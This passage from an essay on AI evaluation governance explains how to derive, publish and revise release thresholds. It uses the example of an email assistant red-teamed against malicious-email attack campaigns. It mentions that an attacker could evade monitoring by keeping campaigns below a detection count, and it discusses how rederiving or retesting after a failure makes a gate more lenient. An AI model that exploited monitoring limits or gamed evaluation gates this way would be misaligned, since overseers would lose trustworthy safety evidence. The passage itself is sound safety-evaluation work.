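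| Permitted adjustment | The owner may tighten the limit to as little as 2%; loosening it requires a new derivation |
| Owner and approver | Head of security; risk committee, excluding anyone responsible for the launch |
| Override | Chief risk officer only, with a written reason, for at most 30 days |
| Expiry | 3 September, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The entry counts broken tasks because repeated attempts on one task aren't independent. Testing 59 tasks 100 times each takes about as many attempts as the formula for independent attempts requires, and also shows how weaknesses are spread across tasks.

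The company could have used those 59 tasks and allowed no breaks. It chose 93 because of the cost of a false block. A version that an attacker can break on only 1% of tasks would fail the smaller test 45% of the time and the larger one 24% of the time. A false block costs $30,000, so the larger test saves an average of about $6,300 on such a version, which justifies the 34 extra tasks if they cost less than that.

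The margin line shows that the decision is weakest in its estimate of 20 campaigns a year, so someone who doubts the pass should start there. If the company should have expected 40, the limit would have been 2.5%, and the company would have needed 119 tasks with no breaks to meet it, not 93.

The entry also assumes that attackers don't know which tasks are weakest. If they can find out, the company needs a separate entry for each kind of task, or a test limited to the most vulnerable kind. It should repair any task that the attacker breaks, even when the gate as a whole passes.

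### Publishing a threshold without helping attackers

Publishing a threshold rarely helps attackers, though developers may object that it does. Someone who knows that a company accepts a 5% risk still doesn't know what to write in a malicious email. Other fields in the report are more sensitive. For example, an attacker who learned that monitoring had stopped a campaign after 60 emails could send 40 and start again from another address.

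McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out dangerous details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The statement is useful only if it confirms something specific, for example that the attacker's budget in the test was at least as large as any the developer had seen. Readers also have to trust the body, but that is easier than trusting a developer with a product to launch.

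A developer can keep a threshold secret until release and still prove that it was set before the test. Before testing, the developer publishes a *cryptographic hash* of the entry recording the threshold, which is a short code computed from the entry's text. Afterwards it publishes the text, and anyone can check that the two match. The entry should include a long random string, because outsiders could otherwise try likely thresholds until one produced the right code. ClinGuard uses hashes this way to reveal later changes to its records. Wu and colleagues warn that a privileged insider could still cut off or replace the records, which is a good reason to publish the hash outside the company.

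Publishing a threshold entry doesn't enable training on the test, which is the other objection, because the entry doesn't contain the test questions. STREAM does ask for a sample question, but Reed and colleagues argue that publishing just one preserves much of the benefit of keeping the rest private. Developers can also black out its dangerous parts. The developer's own staff are best placed to train to a test, and they already know the threshold, so hiding it from the public gives little protection. The company with the email assistant would do better to keep its test tasks away from the training team and draw new ones for each release.

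A published pass mark can still encourage developers to stop improving a product once it passes. Publishing the result and margin reduces this, because customers can then tell a product that barely passed from one that passed easily.

### Events that should reopen a threshold

After most updates to a system, the developer only needs to rerun the test and compare the result with the existing threshold. The developer needs to recalculate the threshold when one of the inputs used to derive it has changed. For a sampling-variance threshold, those inputs are the test and the spread of its results. For an exploitability-driven threshold, they are the attackers and the harm they can do.

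| Event | Sampling-variance threshold | Exploitability-driven threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update with none of the changes below | Run the test again | Run the test again |
| New capability | Run the test again | Derive again if a success could now do more harm |
| Saturated test | Derive again on a harder test | Keep the limit; run a harder test |
| Changed grader or test set-up | Derive again, and retest the old version | Keep the limit; run the test again and recheck the sample size |
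| New tools or more users | Add questions about the new uses, then derive again | Derive again |
| New kind of attack | No change | Add the attack and run the test again; derive again if attacks have become cheaper or more frequent |
| Incident | Derive again if the gate missed a drop that mattered | Derive again if the harm or number of attempts exceeded the estimate; otherwise run the test again with the incident included |
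| New law | Usually no change | Derive again if the law sets a limit or changes the cost of failure |
| Better baseline data | Derive again | Derive again if the data concern attempts, harm or the attacker's budget |
| Expiry | Check every input, then renew or derive again | Check every input, then renew or derive again |

A change of grader shows why the two columns differ. The regression gate uses 200 questions, the old and new versions disagree on 10% of them, and a drop of 3.7 points fails. If a less consistent grader raises the disagreement to 20%, the same formula gives a threshold of 5.2 points, even though the system hasn't changed. Doubling the number of questions restores the old threshold, which is better than accepting a more permissive gate. The email assistant's 5% limit doesn't change, because a worse grader doesn't make stolen mail less harmful.

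New tools have the opposite effect. Suppose the email assistant can now make payments, and the cost of a successful campaign rises from $50,000 to $250,000. The limit falls from 5% to 1%, and the company needs 299 tasks with no breaks to show that the assistant meets it. The old test result no longer justifies a release, although it is still accurate.

Thresholds can also be too strict, and the same events can reveal this. If a year of records showed only five campaigns, the email company's derivation would allow a limit of 20%. Its risk committee might reasonably refuse to raise the limit that far after one quiet year, especially since the records include only the campaigns that someone noticed, but it should consider the evidence.

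### Why a failed gate doesn't reopen its threshold

A gate exists to stop some releases, so some failures are expected. A failure provides information about the system, but it doesn't change the harm, the attackers or the noise in the test, which are what the threshold depends on.

Reopening a threshold only after failures would also make it more lenient over time, even if everyone involved were honest. Estimates of harm are uncertain, so a second derivation may come out stricter or looser by chance. If each is equally likely, a team that rederives the threshold up to three times, stopping at the first looser result, has an 88% chance of getting one. Repeating the test has a similar effect. A version exactly at the email company's limit has a 5% chance of passing a single run, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

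Sometimes a failure leads the developer to a real fault, such as a grader that counted harmless replies as successful attacks. The fault is then the reason to reopen the threshold. The developer can check its reasoning by asking whether it would have corrected the same fault if the system had passed. It should also look for faults after some passes, because a team that investigates only failures will find only the errors that made its gates too strict.

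When a real trigger appears after a failure, people who don't know the score should derive the new threshold. This is practical for the email gate, since staff can estimate the number of campaigns and their cost without seeing the test results. If the new threshold is looser, the company should test the system on fresh tasks, and someone with no stake in the launch should approve the change. The old threshold stays in force in the meantime. McCaslin and colleagues accept that new facts can justify a different reading after pre-registration, provided the developer acknowledges the change.

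The validation report should give the decision under both the old and the new threshold. Li and colleagues' template for recording faults in an audit would work well for this. It covers how the fault was found, which results it affected, what readers would have seen and believed, how far each result moved after the repair, and what remains unfixed. They say a record cannot be audited if it omits the misleading result or the size of the correction.

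Loosening a threshold should require stronger evidence than tightening it, at least where the harm is serious. Bayizere couldn't trace the 95% requirement to any source, but he kept it because he thought loosening a safety threshold without evidence would be worse. That is reasonable as a temporary rule, but if nobody ever looks for the evidence, an arbitrary number can block good systems for years. The expiry date limits this by requiring the owner to justify the number again, even when every recent version has passed.
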